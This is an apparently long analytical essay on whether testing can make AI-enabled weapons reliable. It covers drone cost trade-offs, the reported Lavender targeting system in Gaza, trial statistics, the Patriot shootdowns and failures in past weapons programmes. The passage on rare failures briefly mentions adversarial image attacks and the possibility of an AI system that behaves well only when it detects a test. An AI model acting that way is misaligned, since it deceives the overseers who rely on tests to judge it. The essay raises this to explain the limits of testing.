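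The same reasoning shows which tests a commander will pay for. If one set of trials would raise the drone's hit rate from 20 to 40 per cent, a commander who ignores outside harm would pay up to $1,000 more per drone for them, because a $2,000 drone with a 40 per cent hit rate still costs $5,000 per hit. If a different set would leave the hit rate unchanged but halve the rate of dangerous failures, preventing $100,000 of expected harm with every launch, the same commander would pay nothing for them, while one who counted 1 per cent of the harm would pay up to $1,000 per drone.

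A military's desire for reliable weapons motivates it to test only for failures whose consequences it bears. Even when it tests a weapon thoroughly, it may be checking mainly for wasted shots.

A better hit rate sometimes also reduces the number of dangerous failures per hit. At a hit rate of 20 per cent, the drone needs five launches per hit, so if 1 per cent of launches fail dangerously, there is one dangerous failure for every 20 hits. If guidance software raised the hit rate to 80 per cent and changed nothing else, there would be one for every 80 hits. But the software might also add dangerous failures, because it continues the attack after the radio link is lost, when the pilot can no longer call it off if a bus drives into view.

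### Who pays for each kind of failure

| Failure | Who bears most of the cost | Whether the unit will notice |
|---|---|---|
| The drone crashes, misses or fails to explode | The unit that launched it, or whoever supplies its drones | Yes, within days |
| It hits friendly troops | Soldiers on the same side | Usually, because the survivors report it |
| It kills civilians | The victims and their families | Often not, especially behind enemy lines |
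| It hits another country's forces or escalates the conflict | Other countries, and the people of both sides | Too rare to learn from experience |

Commanders have the strongest incentive to avoid failures that waste weapons, but Jajcay's experience shows that even this incentive can be weak when someone else supplies the drones.

Harm to friendly troops falls on the army itself, so senior commanders have good reason to take nearly all of it into account. The Small Wars Journal warns that FPV drones increase this risk because they make it harder for units to coordinate their use of airspace and radio frequencies. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian soldiers switching on portable jammers whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. Soldiers would soon jam a drone that threatened their own side, and their complaints would reach headquarters.

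Civilians, particularly those living under enemy control, have no comparable way to get the army's attention. A single team may also fly too few drones to see a rare but dangerous failure, or may mistake such a failure for a success.

An army's headquarters could learn about a danger that no single team could detect, but only if someone investigated what the army's drones had hit. Ukraine used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy. If 1 per cent of them failed dangerously, that would be more than 2,000 cases a month.

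Even a large army might have no experience of an autonomous weapon starting an unwanted war until one did, so its leaders have to guess at the risk, and they may guess too low. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, and were told that its effects were uncertain. Players, especially those who knew little about nuclear strategy, disregarded the uncertainty in the hope of escaping the crisis. The game was about cyber weapons, but a leader with an untested AI system and no good options might reason the same way.

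### The error rate accepted for Lavender

The most detailed account of a military choosing how much error to accept concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used to select people in Gaza for attack. Humans authorise the strikes, so Lavender is AI-enabled decision support. The account comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputes much of the account.

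According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At first, the army used it only as an aid. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

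Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically." Another, an officer, described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

On this account, the army tested its system before relying on it, learned the error rate, and accepted it. Four of the reliability argument's premises could hold in such a case, and thousands of people would still be wrongly marked for attack, because the army judged a system with that error rate to be useful.

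The officers described costs that fit the formula closely. Three of them said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive precision weapons. When the army lowered the score needed for an attack, Lavender began to pick out police and civil defence workers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs", one officer said. Another thought a target was worth an officer's time to verify only if the person was a senior commander. A source said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped mainly because the army was using up too many bombs.

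The 90 per cent figure may also overstate the system's accuracy. It measured whether people in a sample had links to Hamas, but attacks also depended on finding the right person, and people in Gaza often gave their phones to relatives. On days with too few targets, officers accepted lower scores, which would tend to cause more mistakes. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives.

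One of the officers said he trusted the statistical approach more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, since human analysts also make mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate to compare with Lavender's. But a machine that makes fewer mistakes per target can still do more harm if it produces far more targets.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave the Guardian a different account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its rules require analysts to check each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each strike. The IDF also said it used precision-guided weapons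 in a clear majority of strikes, and rejected outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this may be compatible with what the officers said, because a rule may require independent checks that people under pressure cut to 20 seconds. The denial that any such AI exists is harder to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, though the speaker also stressed that humans make the decisions.

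RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection, but that the available evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and risked leading the military to break the laws of war.

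### Why commanders count some of the harm to others

A defender of the reliability argument can reply that real commanders never completely ignore harm to outsiders. The laws of war forbid attacks that target civilians or are expected to do them excessive harm. Armies have their own rules and punish people who break them. Allies can withhold support, and voters can turn against a war. Officers also have consciences, and the senior American officers whom Lushenko surveyed lost more trust in an AI system over civilian deaths than over low precision.

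The American campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria had strict limits on expected civilian deaths. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the operation, said in a 2021 interview cited by +972 Magazine that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. For a low-level enemy commander, the number of civilian deaths allowed was typically zero. Such a limit can rule out a weapon that often hits bystanders, no matter how cheap the weapon is or how little the commander using it cares about bystanders.

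Allies also had some influence in Gaza. Sources told +972 Magazine that American pressure was partly why Israel stopped selecting large numbers of junior militants to bomb in their homes. In April 2024 an Israeli missile killed seven international aid workers, which Israel called a tragic mistake. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the strike had further strained Israel's relations with the United States and other allies. The report didn't attribute the strike to AI, but it shows that harming outsiders can damage a military's relations with its allies. One of the Israeli officers expected the deaths in Gaza to harm Israel later as well, because Hamas would find it easier to recruit bereaved families.

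In the worked example, the missile becomes the better choice once these pressures make a commander count about a sixth of the harm. That seems a modest requirement for a law-abiding military at peace.

But the share can fall quickly in war. Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It had previously allowed none for militants of that rank. One officer recalled the limit dropping to five after a week and then rising again. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses every strike individually. But a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald quotes Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that Israel appeared to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties during the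 war.

Political damage also tends to come late. American pressure built up only after the bombing had begun, and any recruits Hamas gained would appear years later, when other officers would have to fight them.

A military usually decides how much to test a weapon well before it knows what kind of war it will fight. Suppose that in peacetime its officials give harm to outsiders 30 per cent of its full weight. They would reject the $1,000 drone, or insist on trials to make it safer. If they then lowered that weight to 10 per cent during a war, the same drone with the same faults would look like the cheaper weapon.

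## What testing can show about an AI-enabled weapon

The comparison between the drone and the missile assumed that their failure rates were known. The third premise of the reliability argument is that testing can measure these rates. Testing can do this for common failures, but rare, dangerous failures take far more trials to rule out. The results are also misleading if the trials do not resemble the war in which soldiers will use the weapon.

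### How many trials it takes

If the loitering munition's true reliability is *R* and its test flights are independent, the chance that it completes *n* flights without a failure is *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. A munition that is 90 per cent reliable has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten flights without a failure, so ten successful flights are weak evidence of reliability. Its chance of completing 29 is just under 5 per cent, and a less reliable munition's chance is lower. After 29 flights without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the munition is at least 90 per cent reliable.

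In general, to show reliability *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough flights that a drone no better than *R* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all:

*R*<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(*R*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The table applies this at 95 per cent confidence to the $1,000 drone and the $150,000 missile, assuming that each trial destroys the weapon.

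| Reliability to be shown | Failure-free trials | Cost in drones | Cost in missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | $29,000 | $4.4 million |
| 99% | 299 | $299,000 | $45 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $3 million | $449 million |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | $30 million | $4.5 billion |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, used the same formula for explosive devices that work only once. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability with 70 per cent confidence requires about 1,200 destructive tests, which Benedict called "economically prohibitive" in many cases.

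Benedict also showed that the formula lets people report the same result as different combinations of reliability and confidence. Five tests without a failure show 50 per cent reliability with 97 per cent confidence, or 90 per cent reliability with 41 per cent confidence. A contractor who reports only the 90 per cent reliability figure makes a very small test sound impressive.

For a cheap drone, even 2,995 trials are affordable. Ukraine used more than that many FPV drones on an average day in 2025. Missile programmes can run far fewer trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded four developmental flight tests of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2013 fiscal year. Four flights without a failure would show only that reliability is at least 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Missile engineers supplement flight tests with physics, tests of individual parts and simulation,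 but a learned component may have no physical model to rely on.

Testers often settle for less than 95 per cent confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, gives the example of a drone that should average 100 flying hours between failures. The testers fly it for 300 hours and pass it if it fails no more than once. This gives 80 per cent confidence, because a drone that averages exactly 100 hours would pass about one time in five.

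Even so, ordinary testing is good at exposing common failures. A drone that crashes on one flight in five will almost certainly crash during a 29-flight trial. A 2015 assessment by IDA, a research centre that works for the Department of Defense, found that only about half of the systems under the department's oversight met their reliability requirements.

### Rare and dangerous failures

A weapon that is 99.9 per cent reliable in tests can still fail once in every thousand uses, or about 200 times a month for an army that uses drones on Ukraine's scale.

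A trial without failures is also evidence only about the dangers that arose during it. Suppose a bus comes into view on one flight in 50. The drone would then meet a bus about six times in a 299-flight test. If it spared all six, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it spares buses at least 61 per cent of the time, even though the test as a whole showed 99 per cent reliability.

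The testers could put a bus in every trial, and do the same for any other danger that somebody thinks of in advance. This also forces a choice between two kinds of error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) shows this with software that estimates shoppers' ages. Mistaking a child for an adult may break the law, while mistaking an adult for a child only wastes a shop assistant's time. The researchers set the software cautiously enough to catch every child in the test, then measured how many adults it let through unchecked. In a simulation with 60 children, 82 per cent of adults got through. In another with 600 children, which happened to include an unusually old-looking one, the figure fell to 71 per cent.

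Engineers could set the drone's software in the same way, so that it attacks none of the buses in the test, and then count how many tanks it misses. If the software had to pass a tougher test, the drone could hit fewer tanks, so a commander who gives little weight to civilian deaths has a reason to prefer the easier test.

### What the calculation leaves out

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call the formula a rule of thumb because it assumes that every trial is independent and equally likely to fail. Field trials rarely meet either condition. If testers fly the drone 30 times a day for ten days, and the weather largely decides whether its software works, the 300 flights are closer to ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show 74 per cent reliability, whereas 300 would show 99 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem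 for self-driving cars and finds that confidence depends partly on whether failures come one after another.

A larger error comes from testing in the wrong conditions. Suppose the drone is 99 per cent reliable in summer and 10 per cent reliable in snow, and a tenth of its wartime flights are over snow. Its wartime reliability is then about 90 per cent, but summer tests would put it at 99 per cent however many flights they included. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the situations in which autonomy is most useful, such as a lost radio link, are also those in which current AI is most fragile and nobody can step in.

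Failures are a bigger problem when an enemy is looking for them. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes an experiment in which a neural network identified a picture of a panda with 58 per cent confidence. Researchers then made tiny changes to the picture, calculated to push the network towards a different answer. The new picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

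That attack relied on calculations from inside the network, which an enemy might not have. But it shows why a good average over random trials doesn't guarantee that a weapon will work against an opponent. If one paint pattern in a million fools the drone, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who finds it can put it on every tank. Passing every trial also could not, by itself, rule out an AI system with misaligned goals that behaved well only when it detected a test.

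An AI-enabled weapon's performance also depends on the machines and people it works with. The National Academies warned in 2023 that tests must account for failures that spread when several AI-enabled systems work together. Operators can also make a good system perform badly or compensate for a bad one's flaws, effects that a test of the software alone would miss. In a Pentagon air-combat programme, expert pilots often took control from the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

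Finally, a drone's software may change between testing and use in war. Retraining it to recognise a new tank may also change how the drone reacts to a bus. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some fresh road testing. With machine learning, data from earlier versions probably cannot support a claim about the new one.

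The Army began a user test of one Patriot software version in May 2012 and didn't finish the repeat tests until January 2013. The Pentagon now wants to deploy new AI models within 30 days. A team that needed 2,995 clean flights in that time would have to fly about 100 a day.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to an aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

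Patriot's software identified targets and largely ran the engagement, though it did not use modern machine learning. The system also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

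The board found several causes for the shootdowns. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot also operated mostly automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq its crews faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

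The shootdowns show how hard it is to measure rare failures. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, or about one in 20,000. Testers would need around 61,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that low. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, so a tester could also honestly report the same two losses as 18 per cent of engagements.

Some people had seen the fault coming. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. An Army briefing, obtained by Government Executive and reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also said that too few aircraft had been identified correctly during exercises in the region. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the identification problem had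 never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

The Army assumed that Patriot's operators would catch the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley it never tested that assumption. Its training taught crews to follow drills and trust the system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The tests had covered the software's fault but not the crew's ability to make up for it, so they didn't measure how reliable the software and crew were together.

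When the Army later tested new software meant to fix these problems, similar errors appeared. Hawley also found that the soldiers in the trial were not adequately trained, which made the results less trustworthy. The Army still mostly ignored the problems with the operators when it requested the software's release.

### From early warnings to self-driving cars

JASON, a group of government advisers, doubted in 2017 that testers could adequately evaluate modern AI. It wrote that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was weak on reliability and verification. It said that nobody could know how a network would respond to every possible input, and that the network would always get some inputs wrong. JASON suggested making the network one part of a larger system, with other parts to supervise it.

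A simple program that keeps a drone inside a mapped area can reduce how much testers have to prove, because engineers can check that program line by line. But a program that kept the drone from hitting buses would have to recognise buses, and testers would again have to prove that it does so reliably.

RAND Corporation researchers wrote in a 2019 study that AI testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where lives depended on them (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2019). In a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) predicted that most AI in weapons would take more than ten years from 2019 to reach large-scale use in the US military. AI-guided drones reached large-scale use in Ukraine about six years after 2019.

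JASON was more hopeful about self-driving cars, and in 2017 it thought policy was holding them back more than technology was. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses the cars' record since then to judge how AI weapons might fail. Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, notes that militaries rarely share information about failures, while American regulators require companies to report self-driving crashes.

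She sorts California crashes from 2023 into four groups:

| Type of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car probably braked for something that was not there, and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% | No |
| The car responded badly to someone's unexpected action | 33% | No |
| The car failed to detect something | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

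On this count, 83 per cent of the crashes were of types that became known only after the cars were on public roads. In the worst known case, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car run by Cruise. The car detected her and braked, but still hit her. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. A test of whether the car could detect a pedestrian and brake would not have revealed its failure to detect her underneath.

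The crash data give each group's share of crashes but not how often the cars crashed. Cummings infers the false detections from rear-end collisions, but some of these may have other causes, since rear-end collisions also make up around 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Her separate case against generative AI in weapons relies partly on 2024 studies in which it did poorly at mathematics, and newer models have done better.

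Failures may be harder to predict in AI-enabled weapons than in self-driving cars. The cars were driven for years on mapped streets where nobody was trying to destroy them, and their developers still failed to anticipate the two most common types of crash.

### Simulation and monitoring after fielding

Simulation could provide many more test flights, but it would show how reliable the drone is only in the simulated world. A computer might fly the drone a million times in a week, and a million flights without a failure would show more than 99.999 per cent reliability under the simulated conditions. If the programmers left out wet snow on a camera lens, those flights would not test how the drone handles it.

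Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a simulated drone attacks a bus at dusk, engineers can recreate the scene on a range and see whether the real drone does the same. They can also simulate combinations of fog, jamming and decoys that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage. Cummings argues that developers who test only in simulation may never find some faults, and that driving on real roads was essential to finding the faults in self-driving cars.

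The military can also keep collecting evidence after fielding. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this works for airliners. Aircraft in the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, whereas a new type might make only about a thousand test flights before entering service. The test flights, together with engineering evidence that the software has no faults, may justify confidence in a small fleet for its first six months. If nothing goes wrong, the flights made in that time justify confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

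An army could introduce a drone in the same gradual way, but it would need to start with a small number, keep the software unchanged and find out about every failure. In war, it is likely to want thousands of drones at once and to update them whenever the enemy adapts. It may also never learn of some of the drones' mistakes, whereas airline crashes are hard to miss.

Monitoring can still catch a gradual decline, for example as the enemy changes its vehicles and the training data go out of date. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends repeated checks for this reason, though it notes that experts have not agreed how often to repeat them. But monitoring may reveal a dangerous failure only after the weapon has, for example, destroyed a bus.

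### Weaker standards for foundation models

All these problems become harder when the software has no single purpose. One example is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and governments hold these models to weaker standards than other systems on which lives depend. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry.

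They compare the models with equipment that engineers rate by safety integrity level. At level 1, the lowest, equipment must work between 90 and 99 per cent of the times it is needed. At level 4 it must work more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure that officers gave for Lavender would only just reach level 1, although the levels were not designed for systems that list people to attack.

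Tests alone could hardly establish level 4, because each version would need almost 30,000 trials without a failure. Engineers therefore also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability.

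They also object to general benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, whereas a model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether it can pick out military targets in intercepted Arabic phone calls. "Red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model, has the same weakness if it ignores how the military will use the model.

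The paper compares definitions and procedures, and does not measure how often any military model fails. It also rejects human performance as a standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst would reasonably want to know which makes fewer mistakes, but finding out would also require a test of the actual job.

The Federation of American Scientists memo is more optimistic about benchmarks and proposes building them around military tasks and conditions. But it agrees that the Department of Defense has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. Without them, the company that sells a model may strongly influence what counts as passing.

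This weakens the reliability argument even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a general refuses to accept the loitering munition until testers show that it is 99 per cent reliable. They fly it 299 times without a failure and report that it has met the standard. The general could read an entirely accurate report and still not learn that all the flights took place in July, that only six involved a bus, or that the company has since updated the software.

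The result may even make people less careful. The West Point cadets followed advice more readily when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and operators who hear that the drone is 99 per cent reliable may watch it less closely. Officials who want to field the drone quickly would also not have to overrule the general, who already has the proof of reliability he or she asked for.

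## Who decides to field a weapon: evidence from past programmes

The fourth premise of the reliability argument is that people who want reliable weapons can delay fielding until they get them. Suppose the general who asked for a 99 per cent reliable drone does notice that all the test flights took place in July. The general can ask for winter trials, but the programme manager has promised deliveries by spring, the company has hired workers, and a minister has announced the drone. Whether the trials happen depends on who has the final say and what each of them stands to lose.

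### What each party gains and loses

| Party | What it gains from testing | What it loses by delay |
|---|---|---|
| Troops who will use the weapon | Fewer deaths and wasted missions | They fight on with older weapons, or with none |
| The office that must deliver it | Early warning of faults, while they are cheap to fix | Its deadline, and perhaps its funding |
| Political leaders | Less risk of a scandal later | A visible answer to a threat, and sometimes jobs at home |
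| Suppliers | Results that help to sell the weapon | Income, and orders that may go to a competitor |

All four gain something from testing, but all except the troops usually suffer from delay sooner than from a faulty weapon. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, described the effect on programme managers. A failed test could make a programme look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts, so managers had "perverse incentives" to postpone difficult tests and to say little about the results.

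A manager can respond to these incentives and still want a reliable weapon. Suppose a cold-weather test of the drone has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a fault that would delay the programme by a year and put its budget at risk. Without the test, any such fault will probably stay hidden for five years, by which time the manager will have another job. The manager can therefore avoid almost all the risk of serious trouble by postponing the test.

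GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that weapons programmes regularly begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests then reveal faults, costs rise and schedules slip, and programmes cite the testing as a cause of the delay.

Troops who use a weapon have the most to gain from testing it but often have little influence over the tests. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the organisations that operate the Navy's ships do not consistently help plan the tests of new ones.

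### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. The Navy's torpedo station designed, built and tested it under the Bureau of Ordnance, so anyone who found a fault would have to admit to their own organisation's mistake. Money was short in the 1930s, and each torpedo cost about $10,000. The Navy also kept its new magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, secret even from most crews. It tried the exploder with live warheads only twice, in 1926, and one of the two torpedoes did not explode.

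When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the torpedoes had three serious faults. They ran about ten feet deeper than their settings, the magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all, and the backup contact exploder tended to jam when a torpedo struck a ship squarely. Each fault hid the next. For example, when a torpedo passed far beneath its target, nobody could learn whether its contact exploder worked.

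Submarine crews discovered the faults, and the bureau at first blamed the crews. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, the admiral who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net and measured their depth from the holes. The bureau accepted the result in August. In June 1943 Chester Nimitz, the head of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. A month later a submarine hit a stationary Japanese tanker with torpedo after torpedo that did not explode. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, found the jamming and designed a repair. Submarines had the repaired exploder by the autumn of 1943, about 21 months after they began using the torpedo in combat.

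The crews did insist on a working weapon, which is consistent with the reliability argument, but they could not do so until they were already using a faulty one in combat. They also had an admiral who could run tests without the bureau's permission, and the fault appeared in nearly every attack.

### The Sergeant York gun

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted an armoured anti-aircraft gun to protect its tanks from Soviet helicopters. To get one quickly, it asked companies to combine existing parts, such as an old tank chassis and a radar derived from a fighter aircraft's, and largely left them alone to do it. It chose Ford Aerospace's design, the Sergeant York, in 1981 and began buying the gun before realistic operational testing.

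The radar had trouble picking out low-flying helicopters against the ground, and the chassis could not keep up with the Army's new tanks. Newer Soviet helicopters could also fire from beyond the gun's range. Early trials had exposed some of these problems, but the Army kept buying the gun. In 1985, the Pentagon's new independent test office assessed operational tests that showed the gun was little better than the weapons it was meant to replace. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

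This is the best of the older cases for the fourth premise, since testing stopped a weapon before soldiers had to fight with it. But the Army, whose tank crews would have depended on the gun, wanted to keep it. Testers and a politician from outside the service stopped it four years after the Army had chosen it.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. Any aircraft with rotors can lose lift if it descends quickly at low forward speed, because it sinks into its own disturbed air, a condition called vortex ring state. In an ordinary helicopter this may cause a hard landing. The V-22 has a rotor on each side, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft can roll over and dive.

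Developmental flight tests began in February 1997 and fell behind almost immediately. To save time and money, the programme cut the tests that covered this hazard from 103 flight conditions to 49, then flew only 33. GAO found that the 16 conditions the programme skipped were at low speeds and high weights. Managers also requested 21 waivers from requirements for the operational tests. The aircraft began those tests without clearance to fly in icing conditions or to practise air combat manoeuvres.

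In April 2000, during operational testing, a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing all 19 marines on board. The Navy's testers later reported that incomplete earlier testing had left the flight manual without a strong enough warning to pilots. The simulator didn't reproduce the loss of control either. The full set of tests might not have prevented the crash, because the hazard was already known and the programme had set a limit on how fast pilots should descend. However, the aircraft rolled more violently than the programme's staff had expected.

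Crash investigators, the Pentagon's test office and GAO all called for more testing or more knowledge before full production of the V-22. After a second fatal crash that December, the aircraft was grounded for 17 months, and new tests ran from May 2002 until June 2005. Correcting the problems therefore took about five years. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports that four crashes during development killed 30 people, and quotes the programme manager as saying, "Meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing every possible test.

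Of the kinds of failure in the earlier table, harm to an army's own troops was the one senior commanders had good reason to take into account. The V-22 was dangerous mainly to marines, but the Marine Corps still pressed for it because its leaders badly wanted to replace their ageing helicopters. Even some of the users helped to hide its faults. The commander of the V-22 maintenance squadron admitted falsifying records to make the aircraft look easier to maintain. Politicians and suppliers also pushed for the V-22. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it in 1989, partly because of its cost, members of Congress whose districts had the manufacturers' factories helped to save it.

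### The F-35, and why slow programmes still skip tests

The United States put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, later called "acquisition malpractice". Planners wanted to save time by building aircraft while testing them, and assumed that simulation and good design would leave few problems for the tests to find.

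Flight and ground tests of the F-35 found unexpected problems. The hook on the Navy's version failed to catch the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier's deck, and parts of the airframe cracked earlier than they should have. The manufacturer had to modify aircraft it had already delivered. The Pentagon did not formally approve full-rate production until March 2024, more than 17 years after the first flight. About 1,000 aircraft already existed by then, so an official could have prevented very little by withholding approval.

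The F-35 nevertheless took 25 years, by Scharre's count, to go from the first idea to the first operational deployment. A military can move slowly through some stages of developing a weapon and rush others. Scharre concludes that a sluggish bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding".

This is another reason not to read slow adoption of AI as a sign of care. Slow adoption may even cause haste. The V-22 programme cut its tests because it was late. Testing is easy to cut because most of it comes near the end, when managers have already used the time and money they planned for everything else. Delays are also common. GAO reported that the Pentagon's expected time to deliver a first usible version averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes in 2025, up from 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. The loitering munition's winter trials would be more likely to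 be cut if the programme were two years behind schedule than if it were on time.

### Replicator

The Replicator programme began with a deadline of August 2025. It promised thousands of autonomous systems and delivered hundreds. The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains as comparatively low-cost and ones the Pentagon is more willing to lose. An officer who expects to lose many drones has less reason to insist that each one works.

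The Pentagon did too little to check the systems before choosing them. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. Some then proved unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could control many different drones at once.

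The Washington Times (2025) reported that these problems reduced the number of drones that reached units by the deadline, though the exact number is secret. A few days later, it reported that the Pentagon had since moved the programme to a new group under Special Operations Command. Contracts continued regardless. MeriTalk quoted officials who said that thousands more drones were on order, and described this as major progress.

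Faults slowed Replicator without anyone having to argue for delay, because the military cannot field a drone that has not been built or can't connect to its control software. A drone that flies well but occasionally attacks the wrong vehicle could still be fielded. Outsiders also cannot tell how much testing the delivered drones had. The Congressional Research Service lists as a key issue whether Congress has enough information to oversee Replicator.

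### German and British trials of strike drones

The German army plans to give its new armoured brigade in Lithuania two types of loitering munition that use AI to find targets: the Virtus, made by the German company Stark, and the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing. As Germany will use them, neither is an autonomous weapon system, because the software proposes a target and an operator decides whether to attack.

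To save time, the German defence ministry let development, testing, qualification and preparation for service overlap. Qualification is the German process for proving that a weapon is safe and effective enough to use. *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (Defense News, 2026) notes that such overlap typically increases risk, particularly with new technology. A similar approach went wrong with the F-35.

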